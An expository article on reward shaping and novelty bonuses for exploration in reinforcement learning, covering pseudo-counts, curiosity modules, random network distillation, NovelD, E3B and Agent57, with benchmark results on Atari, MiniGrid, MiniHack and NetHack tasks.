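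Andrychowicz and colleagues gave two possible reasons. A distance reward differs greatly from the success condition, which depends only on whether the object is close enough at the end. It also penalizes clumsy attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. For example, if the penalty is the squared distance in metres, the best of the versions they tried, a box 20 cm from the target incurs a penalty of 0.04 per step. If a clumsy push is equally likely to move the box 10 cm closer or 10 cm further away, the penalty becomes 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05. The arm therefore does better to leave the box alone until it can push accurately.

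This experiment replaced the success signal with the distance reward, so it did not test adding one to the other. Later work also did not reproduce the complete failure. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested similar arm tasks and a simulated human-like hand. DDPG with HER could learn from distance rewards, though it still did best with the success signal. The paper's explanation is partly that a network can predict success or failure more easily than a complicated function of distances and rotations. DDPG without HER usually learned more easily from distance rewards.

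Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, found a trade-off between learning speed and the quality of the final policy. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target, with 30 runs for each reward. The arm learned faster with a distance reward plus a bonus for being on target than with −1 per step, but the final policies trained on −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they even scored better on the distance reward than the policies trained on it. However, the two conditions also differed in when episodes ended. With −1 per step, episodes ended when the arm stopped at the target, while with the distance reward they always lasted 1,000 steps.

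### Potentials from a vision-language model

Distance is easy to compute but often a poor measure of progress. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) obtained potentials from a vision-language model. During training, the model repeatedly compares pairs of images from the robot's experience and picks the one closer to a goal given as a short text description. A second network learns from these comparisons to score each image, and the score is used as the potential.

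The experiments covered seven simulated robot tasks, four from the Meta-World collection and three from Franka Kitchen, with five runs per task. They compared the method with the sparse task reward alone, a reward designed by people, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. To make the comparison fair, RL-VLM-F also received the task reward. The experiments also measured how often the model chose the correct image. Always choosing the same position would be correct 49.5 percent of the time.

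| Task | Correct choices | Effect of the learned potential |
|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Better than sparse reward |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Better than sparse reward |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Better than sparse reward |
| Press button | 59.4% | Better than sparse and human-designed rewards |
| Open window | 54.7% | Better than sparse reward |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly better than sparse reward |
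| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than sparse reward |

On the button and window tasks, every run with the learned potential came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. Learning was slower and less reliable on the kitchen tasks, even though the model's choices were more accurate there. RL-VLM-F, which uses the same kind of fallible judgement as a reward, did about as well as the learned potential on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. Overall, these judgements did less harm when used as a potential than when used as a reward.

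Part of the gain may come from the more varied exploration that a changing potential causes, rather than from the model's judgement. In a further test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with correct answers and flipped a fixed share of them. Learning was clearly faster once 60 percent of the answers were right. Agents trained with only wrong answers started more slowly but eventually overtook those with the sparse reward.

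### Checks before training

A designer can first check whether the task needs shaping. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal by chance. In their setup, reaching it about ten times in 20,000 steps was enough for the agent to learn from a reward of −1 per step. They could collect that many steps on real robots in roughly half an hour. Changing the episode time limit sometimes raised the count considerably.

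If shaping is still needed, its scale is easy to check. For a task with a single reward at the goal, the largest potential should be below that reward, so that the step into the goal still gives a positive total reward. In the vision-language experiments, the goal reward was 1, and Müller and Kudenko capped the potential at 0.9.

The designer can then compute R + F for a typical step forward, a step back and a step that changes nothing. Only the step forward should exceed (1 − γ)Q₀. For a neural network, the designer can roughly estimate Q₀ by evaluating the untrained network on sample states. In the Cart Pole and Mountain Car experiments, untrained networks usually gave values between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.99, values in this range move the threshold from zero by at most 0.01, which is negligible compared with a task reward of −1 per step but larger than the 0.004 rise per step on the 250-step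 route. Averaging R + F over random actions is also useful, since the arm that stopped touching the box had learned that doing nothing was better than a clumsy attempt.

Finally, the designer can record a few successful runs, by steering the agent or writing a simple script, and plot the potential along them. It should rise over most of each run. Shaping can still help if there are short dips, as it did in Mountain Car, where the speed drops to zero whenever the car changes direction. Long falls are more serious. If the potential is the negative straight-line distance to a maze's exit, an agent on a route that first leads away from the exit is penalized for every step away, and it may keep turning back. The plots can reveal such falls only on the recorded routes, so the potential may still fall along a better route that nobody has recorded.

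## How is a novelty bonus calculated?

To calculate a novelty bonus, the designer needs a measure of how familiar each state is to the agent, and the simplest one is a count of visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including the present visit, a common choice is

F = β/√N(s),

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. With β = 0.1, the agent receives 0.1 on its first visit to a state, 0.05 on its fourth and 0.01 on its hundredth. Most later bonuses try to get the same effect in environments where the agent can't simply count.

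### Why the square root?

When an agent estimates how good an action is by averaging the results of N tries, its typical error is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many tries halve it. A bonus proportional to 1/√N raises each estimate by roughly the amount it may be too low. An action the agent has hardly tried is then rated as good as it could plausibly be, so the agent tries it. The bonus shrinks with each try, and if the results are poor, the agent switches to other actions.

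Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman proved a guarantee for an algorithm of this kind in 2008. Their agent keeps a table with the average reward R̂(s, a) for each action in each state, and with the states that followed. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, N(s, a), and calculates values from

V(s) = highest, over all actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) + β/√N(s, a).

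Because the bonus is part of the value, it spreads backwards through the table like any other reward. The agent can therefore plan a many-step route to something unfamiliar, whereas an ε-greedy agent would follow such a route only by luck. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the bonus covers the agent's uncertainty about both the rewards and the transitions, which makes it possible to bound how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

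Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009 that an algorithm whose bonus is at most β/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour on all but a limited number of steps, whatever the value of β. For example, if an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the typical error of its average reward after 100 tries is 0.05. With β = 1, the square-root bonus β/√N is 0.1, which still covers this error, but β/N is only 0.01. An agent with the smaller bonus may give up on a good action after a run of low rewards. Kolter and Ng still used a β/N bonus in their own algorithm because they were aiming for a different standard, which was to do nearly as well as an agent that makes ideal use of its prior beliefs.

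### Counting images

These results apply to environments small enough for a table, where the agent returns to each state many times. But even after Bellemare and colleagues shrank each screen of an Atari game to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, about 10¹⁵⁹³ different images were possible. Because enemies move about, exactly the same image seldom appears twice. Nearly every image then has a count of one and earns the full bonus, so the bonus no longer favours one direction over another.

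The agent needs a count that treats similar images as partly the same. Bellemare and colleagues obtained one from a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on earlier images. Their model calculates a probability for each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left, then multiplies these to get the probability of the whole image.

Let ρ be the probability that the model gives an image now, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same image after training on it once more. If the model were simply counting, it would have seen the image N̂ times among n̂ images in total, so that

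ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If a model computes density from actual visit counts, the formula returns the true count. For example, a state seen 2 times in 100 has a density of 0.02, which rises to 3/101, or about 0.0297, after one more visit. The formula gives 0.02 × 0.9703/0.0097 ≈ 2.

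For other models, the pseudo-count depends on how much the model still has to learn about the image. If training on the image once raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. This can happen even if this exact image has never appeared before, because the model has already learned from many similar ones.

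Bellemare and colleagues checked this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, since the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. But both pseudo-counts were much smaller than the real counts.

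The density model must never assign an image a lower probability after seeing it, or the pseudo-count becomes negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the simple model with a neural network, adds that the model must learn more slowly over time. A true frequency changes less with each new observation, but a network with a constant learning rate keeps changing as much as before. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another variant, which derives the pseudo-count by applying the density model to features of the state.

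The bonus is β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the small constant prevents division by zero and limits the bonus to 10β. Bellemare and colleagues also tried β/N̂ on 60 Atari games. The two forms did equally well after 50 million frames, but the square root form was ahead after 200 million. This agrees with the theory for small environments, although the theory does not cover neural networks.

### Predicting the result of an action

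Another way to measure familiarity is to have the agent predict what will happen next and reward it for being wrong. Predicting every pixel is a poor choice because an agent watching leaves move in the wind will never learn to predict them accurately, so it will keep receiving a bonus for watching them.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, designed the intrinsic curiosity module to ignore such details. It works as follows:

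1. An encoder turns the current image s and the next image s′ into short lists of numbers, the features φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model uses both sets of features to guess which action the agent took. Training improves the encoder and the inverse model together, so that the guess becomes more accurate.
3. A forward model uses φ(s) and the action to predict the next features. Call this prediction φ̂(s′).
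4. The bonus is (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists and η sets the scale.

If the forward model predicts the features (0.2, 0.5) and the true ones are (0.6, 0.2), the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and with η = 1 the bonus is half that, 0.125. As the forward model learns this transition, the bonus falls towards zero.

The inverse model keeps the leaves out of the calculation. Their movement doesn't help predict the agent's action, so training doesn't lead the encoder to represent them. The features do include the position of a door that the agent has just opened, because it helps with that prediction. With this bonus and no reward from the game, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

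### Predicting a random network

Even with good features, a forward model can't predict the outcome of a coin toss, and an agent may keep returning to events of this kind. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided this by choosing a question whose answer does not depend on chance. They gave a neural network random weights and never trained it. This target network, f, turns any image into a list of numbers that have no meaning but are always the same for the same image. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the images that the agent meets. The bonus for reaching s′ is the remaining error:

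b(s′) = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The method works because neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. After training on thousands of images of one room, the second network predicts the target's output for that room well, but it will probably make larger errors on images of the room next door, which it hasn't been trained on.

In principle, the second network could learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible image, and then nothing would seem new. Burda and colleagues tested whether this happens by training the second network on handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that other digit was high when there were few training examples of it and fell steadily as the number rose, as a novelty measure should.

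Random network distillation (RND) needs careful scaling of both its inputs and its bonus. The target network can't adapt to its inputs, so Burda and colleagues standardised every pixel by its running mean and standard deviation. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns, because the raw error varies greatly between games and during training.

RND's bonus is a prediction error rather than a visit count, and its formula doesn't specify how quickly that error should fall with each visit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target network's output from a normal distribution instead of keeping it fixed, which makes it possible to analyze mathematically how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. That assumption is doubtful when one network produces them all, because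 similar states may get similar distributions.

### Lifelong and episodic bonuses

All the bonuses so far are lifelong, meaning they compare a state with everything the agent has seen since training began. An episodic bonus compares it only with what the agent has seen in the current episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two in small dungeon games. In one game, the agent had to cross several rooms with walls of lava and received a reward only at the exit. Both bonuses counted visits to map coordinates, and the experimenters varied the number of different maps.

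| Number of maps | Mean reward, lifelong bonus | Mean reward, episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A lifelong visit count is misleading when there are many maps. An agent that has often stood in the top left corner of other maps gets almost no bonus for exploring that corner of a new one, even though the exit may be there.

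Episodic bonuses fail when the agent has to remember dead ends from one episode to the next. Suppose only one of ten corridors leads to the reward, and each episode is just long enough to explore one corridor. An episodic bonus is the same for every corridor, so the agent may keep choosing the same wrong one forever. A lifelong bonus runs out in that corridor, so the agent tries another. In a game of this type with a single fixed map, the agent scored 0.96 with the lifelong bonus and 0.10 with the episodic one.

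The choice of what to count mattered just as much. In the lava rooms with unlimited maps, the lifelong bonus scored zero when Henaff and colleagues counted coordinates and 0.99 when they counted the text messages on the screen instead. A message announcing a wall or a key means the same thing on every map. The experimenters picked these features by hand, though, so this bonus contains some of the designer's knowledge.

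Many newer methods combine the two types. NovelD, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses

b = max(RND(s′) − c × RND(s), 0), if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise.

Here RND(s) is the lifelong bonus from random network distillation and c is a constant. If c = 0.5 and the agent steps from a familiar room with an RND bonus of 0.2 into an unfamiliar one with 0.8, it receives 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. Stepping back would give 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2, which is negative, so the agent receives nothing. NovelD therefore gives a bonus mainly at the border of the known region, and the first-visit rule stops the agent from crossing the border repeatedly for more reward.

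The first-visit rule needs exact counts within the episode, which brings back the problem with images. E3B, which Henaff and colleagues had published in 2022, replaces the count with a calculation on features:

b = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + the sum of φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ over the earlier states sᵢ of the episode.

The features φ come from an inverse model, as in the curiosity module. The matrix C records how much of the feature space the episode has covered, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps C invertible. For example, take two features and λ = 1, and suppose the agent has seen the features (1, 0) nine times. C then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Seeing (1, 0) again gives a bonus of 1/10, while seeing (0, 1) gives 1. An intermediate state, (0.8, 0.6), gives 0.64/10 + 0.36 = 0.424. If every state had its own feature, the bonus would be 1/(N + λ), where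 N is the number of earlier visits in the episode.

E3B and NovelD are both still in use. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested them with several kinds of memory network in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They note that E3B gives a graded bonus at every step, while NovelD gives one at only a few, and that neither bonus is potential-based, so either may change which policy is best. A lifelong bonus at least fades in the long run, whereas an episodic bonus returns in full with each new episode.

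### Montezuma's Revenge

These methods became famous through Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Its first level has 24 rooms. Just to leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and go back to a door. Most agents before 2016 scored close to zero on average.

Bellemare and colleagues added their pseudo-count bonus to a version of DQN. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 rooms and scored 2,461 on average. The same agent without the bonus had visited two rooms. After 100 million frames, the average score with the bonus was 3,439, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

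Two years later, Burda and colleagues used RND with PPO to pass the average human score of 4,753. A standard run of 1.97 billion frames gave a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus. Training with 1,024 copies of the game for 16 billion frames raised the mean to 10,070. In another experiment, agents that received only the bonus as reward consistently found more than half of the rooms.

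Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, then multiplied an episodic bonus by a lifelong one:

b = b_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5).

The episodic bonus is about 1/√n, where n measures how closely the current features resemble their nearest neighbours from the same episode. This bonus is multiplied by a factor α, which is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its average. A state whose error is two standard deviations above average therefore receives triple the episodic bonus. The factor can't fall below 1, so a familiar state still receives the full episodic bonus and the agent keeps exploring. The agent scored an average of about 10,400 on Montezuma's Revenge after 35 billion frames.

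In *Agent57* (2020), Badia, Piot and colleagues improved this agent until it beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection. It needed 78 billion frames to pass the benchmark on the last game, a skiing game, and it scored 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives the full run as 90 billion frames.

| Agent | Frames | Playing time at 60 frames per second | Mean score |
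|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts with DQN | 100 million | 19 days | 3,439 |
| RND | 1.97 billion | 1 year | 8,152 |
| RND, 1,024 copies | 16 billion | 8 years | 10,070 |
| Never Give Up | 35 billion | 18 years | 10,400 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 48 years | 9,352 |

The agents also differ in their learning algorithms, so the table can't show how much each bonus contributed. Never Give Up compares bonuses more directly by training the same base learner with each one for 35 billion frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, the learner scored about 2,300 without a bonus and 10,400 with either plain RND or the more complicated bonus. On Pitfall!, another game with rare rewards, it averaged 8,400 with the complicated bonus and slightly below zero with plain RND. These are averages over three runs, and the experimenters had used both games to choose some of the agent's settings.

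Agent57 needed its long training to get these results. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that on the game Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 after one billion frames and 253,000 after the full run. MEME, the paper's new agent, scored about 84,000 after one billion frames.

### Choosing the weight

In all these agents, the learner receives R + βb, where b is the unweighted bonus. If β is too small, the bonus is negligible next to the learner's other errors, and the agent explores hardly better than it would without one. The agent earns more reward from exploring than from the task if β is too large.

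Badia, Piot and colleagues built a simple test of the second case. An agent starts in a room of 15 by 15 cells that contains only a coin. Touching the coin gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. For a large enough β, the best policy under R + βb is to avoid the coin and visit the rest of the room, which earns a task reward of zero.

Even a small bonus weight β can make the agent leave the coin. Suppose the bonus is 1 for each new cell, γ = 0.99, and the agent is next to the coin with 190 steps left. Taking the coin is worth about 1, and walking on through new cells is worth up to 85β, so the agent can get a higher return by leaving the coin if β is above roughly 0.012.

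β has no standard value because it depends on the scale of both rewards. If a game's designer multiplied all its scores by 100, β would have to be 100 times larger to keep the same balance. Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05 with DQN and 0.01 with another learner, and Malegaonkar and colleagues used 0.03 for both E3B and NovelD. Both groups chose their values by trying several. On games with rare rewards, Never Give Up did best with a maximum weight of 0.3, and worse on average with 0.2 or 0.5. On games with frequent rewards, the weight made little difference.

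Burda and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting each task reward to the range from −1 to 1, rescaling the bonus, and giving the task reward twice the weight of the bonus. They also learned a separate value function for each and added the two together. This let them use a longer planning horizon for the task reward, with a discount factor of 0.999 against 0.99 for the bonus, and end only the task return at "game over". The bonus return continued past that point because an agent that loses all its future bonuses by dying may avoid a dangerous jump into an unexplored room.

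Never Give Up learns 32 policies at once, with weights on the novelty bonus from 0 to 0.3. The experimenters evaluate only the policy with weight 0, which benefits from the others' exploration because all 32 share one network. In Agent57, a separate algorithm picks one of 32 combinations of weight and discount factor at the start of each episode, favouring those that have recently earned the most task reward. On several games it chose exploratory policies early in training and ones with smaller weights later. The designers still had to set the maximum weight.

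The bonus can also fade too quickly. If the RND predictor learns much faster than the policy, the bonus for a new room may be gone before the agent has learned to get there reliably. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of game copies from 32 to 1,024, they trained the predictor on only about 3 percent of the experience so that the bonus would fade at the same rate as before.

Trying several weights doesn't help if none of the agents reaches the task reward, because every weight then scores zero and the scores don't indicate whether to raise or lower β.

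## Do novelty bonuses help when everything else is held equal?

Agents with novelty bonuses made great progress on Montezuma's Revenge between 2016 and 2020, but the later agents also had stronger learning algorithms and up to 900 times as much training. Their designers had often tuned the bonus on that game. Only some experimenters used "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action at random so that the agent can't memorise a fixed sequence of moves. To find out what a bonus contributes, an experimenter has to keep all of this the same and change only the bonus.

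### Four bonuses with one learner

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues compared novelty bonuses with everything else held equal in a 2019 workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, and extended the comparison to 60 Atari games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. It updates its estimates from several successive rewards at once, predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average, and retrains more often on stored transitions that it predicted badly. Every agent trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and the learning curves average five runs.

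Ali Taïga and colleagues tested four bonuses: pseudo-counts with the original density model, pseudo-counts with a neural network, the intrinsic curiosity module, and RND. All four agents also used ε-greedy exploration, so comparing them with an agent that used ε-greedy alone isolates the effect of the bonus. Another agent used NoisyNets, which has no bonus but adds random noise to the network's weights and learns how much to add. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and did not change Rainbow's own settings.

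The table shows the final scores on the seven Atari games that Bellemare and colleagues had classified as hard to explore with sparse rewards.

| Game | ε-greedy only | Pseudo-counts | Pseudo-counts, neural network | Curiosity module | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
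| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −1.8 | −15.7 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped, but the newer ones did not meaningfully beat the oldest. RND finished 3 percent ahead of the original pseudo-counts, which is negligible over five runs of a game where the score rises in large jumps. The choice of learner made more difference than the choice of bonus. With Rainbow, the original pseudo-counts scored 5,119 after 100 million frames, compared with 3,439 in the 2016 experiment with a version of DQN.

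On the other six games, no bonus clearly beat ε-greedy exploration, and on Gravitar all four did much worse. The Private Eye results call for caution because the scores fluctuate widely. The neural-network pseudo-counts had the highest score after 100 million frames, 26,765, but their score fell by more than half by the end of training.

These games got their reputation because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that stronger learners no longer do, and suggest that Rainbow may make a bonus partly redundant. Once the agent has found a rare reward, Rainbow can replay that experience many times, so the agent has less need of a bonus to return to it.

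A later experiment raises similar doubts about another group of games that Bellemare and colleagues classified as hard to explore despite frequent rewards. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) trained PPO on ten of these games with and without an entropy bonus, a small extra term that keeps the choice of actions random. PPO did better without the bonus after 10 million steps, which suggests that these games need little exploration.

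### Easier games, other settings and longer training

A good exploration method should also do little harm in games that don't need it. RND's final score was higher than ε-greedy's on 25 of the 60 games, lower on 34 and equal on one. Most of the gaps are small, but on Chopper Command, for example, RND cut the score from 12,578 to 2,675. The original pseudo-counts raised the score on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028 but reduced it on Elevator Action from 75,946 to zero. NoisyNets, which uses no bonus, beat ε-greedy on 44 of the 60 games.

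Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have favoured settings that explore too much on other games. To check this, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and the original pseudo-counts on five of them: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. The best weight for RND did not change, while the best weight for pseudo-counts fell to a fifth of its earlier value. Scores rose on the games used for tuning, but neither method did better on other easy games.

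They also extended training to one billion frames. This brought almost no improvement on the hard games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. However, they had chosen the settings for 200 million frames, and they acknowledge that retuning for the longer run would probably help. Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, which shows that a bonus can work on a game where all four of these bonuses failed, but it trained for 175 times as many frames as the agents in the table.

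The comparison is also somewhat unfair to RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus, without the separate value functions and other techniques that Burda and colleagues combined with it, and they say these techniques were critical to RND's published results. They expect the techniques to help other bonuses but did not test this. Their experiment therefore measures what each bonus adds to a standard learner, which may be less than it adds to a learner designed around that bonus.

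### Bonuses paid at random

An agent with a novelty bonus may beat one without it for reasons other than novelty. Any bonus changes the rewards from step to step, which could push an agent out of a mediocre routine. Aenugu (2020), in *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning*, tested this idea with random bonuses. On each step, the agent had an even chance of receiving a small extra reward of up to 0.1, regardless of its state.

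The random bonuses improved PPO's score on 23 of 47 Atari games, with large gains on a few, such as Frostbite and Alien. They improved the score of another learner, ACKTR, on 16 of 33. Aenugu takes this as evidence that the disturbance itself helps exploration. But 39 improvements in 80 comparisons is about what one would expect if random bonuses made no difference on average, and the ACKTR baselines came from single runs. The large gains would be more convincing if they reappeared in a second set of runs.

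Random bonuses aren't quite neutral either, because they reward survival. If they are uniform between 0 and 0.1, the agent receives an average of 0.05 per step while it is alive. With γ = 0.99, surviving indefinitely is worth 5, which is a lot if an ordinary success in the game gives a reward of 1. Novelty bonuses are never negative, so they also reward survival. In a game where a longer life means more points, this alone might raise the score.

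The experiment did not compare random bonuses with real novelty bonuses, which Aenugu calls a major limitation. A related test on a pole-balancing task with a sparse reward changed the policy instead of the reward. Steering the agent towards actions it had rarely tried did not work significantly better than adding random noise to its choices.

A stricter control would give an agent the same novelty bonuses at shuffled times, so that they no longer depend on the state. In games with frequent rewards, bonuses produce only small gains, which would be hard to attribute to novelty without this control. The gain on Montezuma's Revenge is harder to explain without novelty, since randomly timed bonuses give an agent no more reason to enter a new room than to stay in a familiar one.

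### Environments that change every episode

An Atari game has the same layout each time, but many newer test environments generate a new map for every episode. In the small dungeon games used by Henaff and colleagues, agents without a bonus scored close to zero, and the right bonus could let them succeed. But a bonus based on counting visits to each coordinate across all episodes was useless in the lava rooms when every map was new.

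Henaff and colleagues attribute this to whether the same features are valuable on every map. The exit moves between maps, so the same coordinates are not always valuable, but the same on-screen messages often are. In one game, the agent must find a key and open a door to reach the exit, and it receives a bonus based on message counts. A lifelong bonus leads the agent to unfamiliar messages until it finds the useful ones. By then it is earning the task reward, which gives it a reason to return to them. In this game, the lifelong bonus scored 0.97 and the episodic one 0.89.

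The same pattern appeared with images. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic house interiors, the experimenters gave agents no task reward and measured only how well they explored. E3B, an episodic bonus, did well, while RND and the curiosity module did poorly. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms never change, RND did well and E3B did poorly.

A designer who can't tell in advance which case applies can multiply the episodic and lifelong bonuses. In the dungeon games, the product of the two counts scored at least 0.83 in all four tests, including those where one of the bonuses failed on its own. Across 16 tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, multiplying E3B by RND or NovelD clearly improved the median result over E3B alone, but adding them did not. The lifelong bonus shrinks during training, so the episodic bonus soon dominates the sum. In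 a product, the lifelong bonus still determines which new states get a larger bonus.

The form of the agent's input also matters. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) trained PPO for 40 million frames on four tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, with five runs per method. When the agent received a compact code for each nearby cell, a bonus based on observation counts worked best on all four tasks. On the largest task with a locked door, PPO alone struggled, but the agent with the count bonus found the key and solved the task.

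The advantage disappeared when the agent saw the same worlds as colour images. Kayal and colleagues had to group similar images with a simple hashing scheme before counting them, and the resulting bonus failed on most tasks. Rewarding random action choices, which requires no measure of familiarity, did slightly better on two of them. The study also tested DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Agents trained this way did worse than plain PPO, though they used 25 million of their 40 million frames to learn those behaviours, which left 15 million for the task.

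### What the agent can remember

A bonus may lead an agent to useful information, but the agent still has to remember it. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained PPO with five kinds of memory network and one network without memory. They tested each network with E3B, with NovelD and with no bonus, and ran every combination ten times.

One task was to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember what it has learned. Without a bonus, the memory networks succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of attempts. The E3B bonus raised the success rate of GatedDeltaNet, a recent type of memory network, from 17 to 63 percent. The rate for the LSTM, an older and common type, rose only from 14 to 17 percent, and the rate for the agent without memory fell from 6 percent to zero.

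A second task required much less memory. The agent had to look at an object near the start and, at a distant junction, choose the side with the matching object. Without a bonus, three of the five memory networks did no better than guessing, at about 50 percent. With E3B, those three reached 91 to 98 percent. They could easily store one object, and the bonus led the agent to look at it. In a third task, the agent received a list of ten symbols and had to repeat it backwards. This task had nothing to explore, and neither bonus made a meaningful difference.

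The experimenters then changed only the reward in the invisible-path task. One version added a shaping reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. Another gave a tiny reward for returning to familiar cells. A third subtracted a small penalty for each step off the path. The table shows the success rates of two of the networks.

| Reward | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | With E3B | With NovelD | LSTM, no bonus | With E3B | With NovelD |
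|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 17% | 63% | 59% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Plus pay for progress | 67% | 65% | 82% | 26% | 18% | 26% |
| Plus pay for known cells | 2% | 62% | 57% | 6% | 18% | 19% |
| Minus a penalty off the path | 0% | 58% | 59% | 0% | 17% | 13% |

A reward for progress helped GatedDeltaNet about as much as a novelty bonus did, and adding E3B to the progress reward gave no further improvement. For four of the five memory networks, adding E3B to this reward made results worse. A reward for known cells was just as frequent, but the agent learned nothing useful from it, and adding novelty bonuses restored the usual performance. This is good evidence that frequent rewards don't make a novelty bonus unnecessary unless the agent can also learn from them what the task requires.

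The penalty is a realistic trap. It doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that has learned the path never incurs it. During training, however, the agent learned to avoid every penalty by staying on cells it had already found to be safe, and all six networks ended with a success rate of zero. E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, but GatedDeltaNet started exploring again with either one, so the bonus apparently didn't have to be larger than the penalty.

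### NetHack and Craftax

NetHack is much larger than these test environments. The player descends through about fifty randomly generated dungeon levels full of monsters and objects. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the game as a test for learning agents, predicted that novelty bonuses would probably not be enough, because almost everything an agent meets in the game is new.

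*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) compared agents on five NetHack tasks. Novelty bonuses barely improved the game's ordinary score. When the only reward was for reaching the second dungeon level, agents with the RND bonus had the best final success rate of all the methods. When the reward came only at the third or fourth level, neither agents with RND nor agents without a bonus ever succeeded. The E3B and NovelD bonuses did no better than RND.

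*BeBold* (2020), which presented an early form of NovelD, provides some evidence on the other side. It reported that its method did better on NetHack than RND and a learner without a bonus, but none of these agents could find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. A later paper, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), left novelty bonuses out of its NetHack experiments because a 2023 study had found no improvement from them, so it isn't a second negative result.

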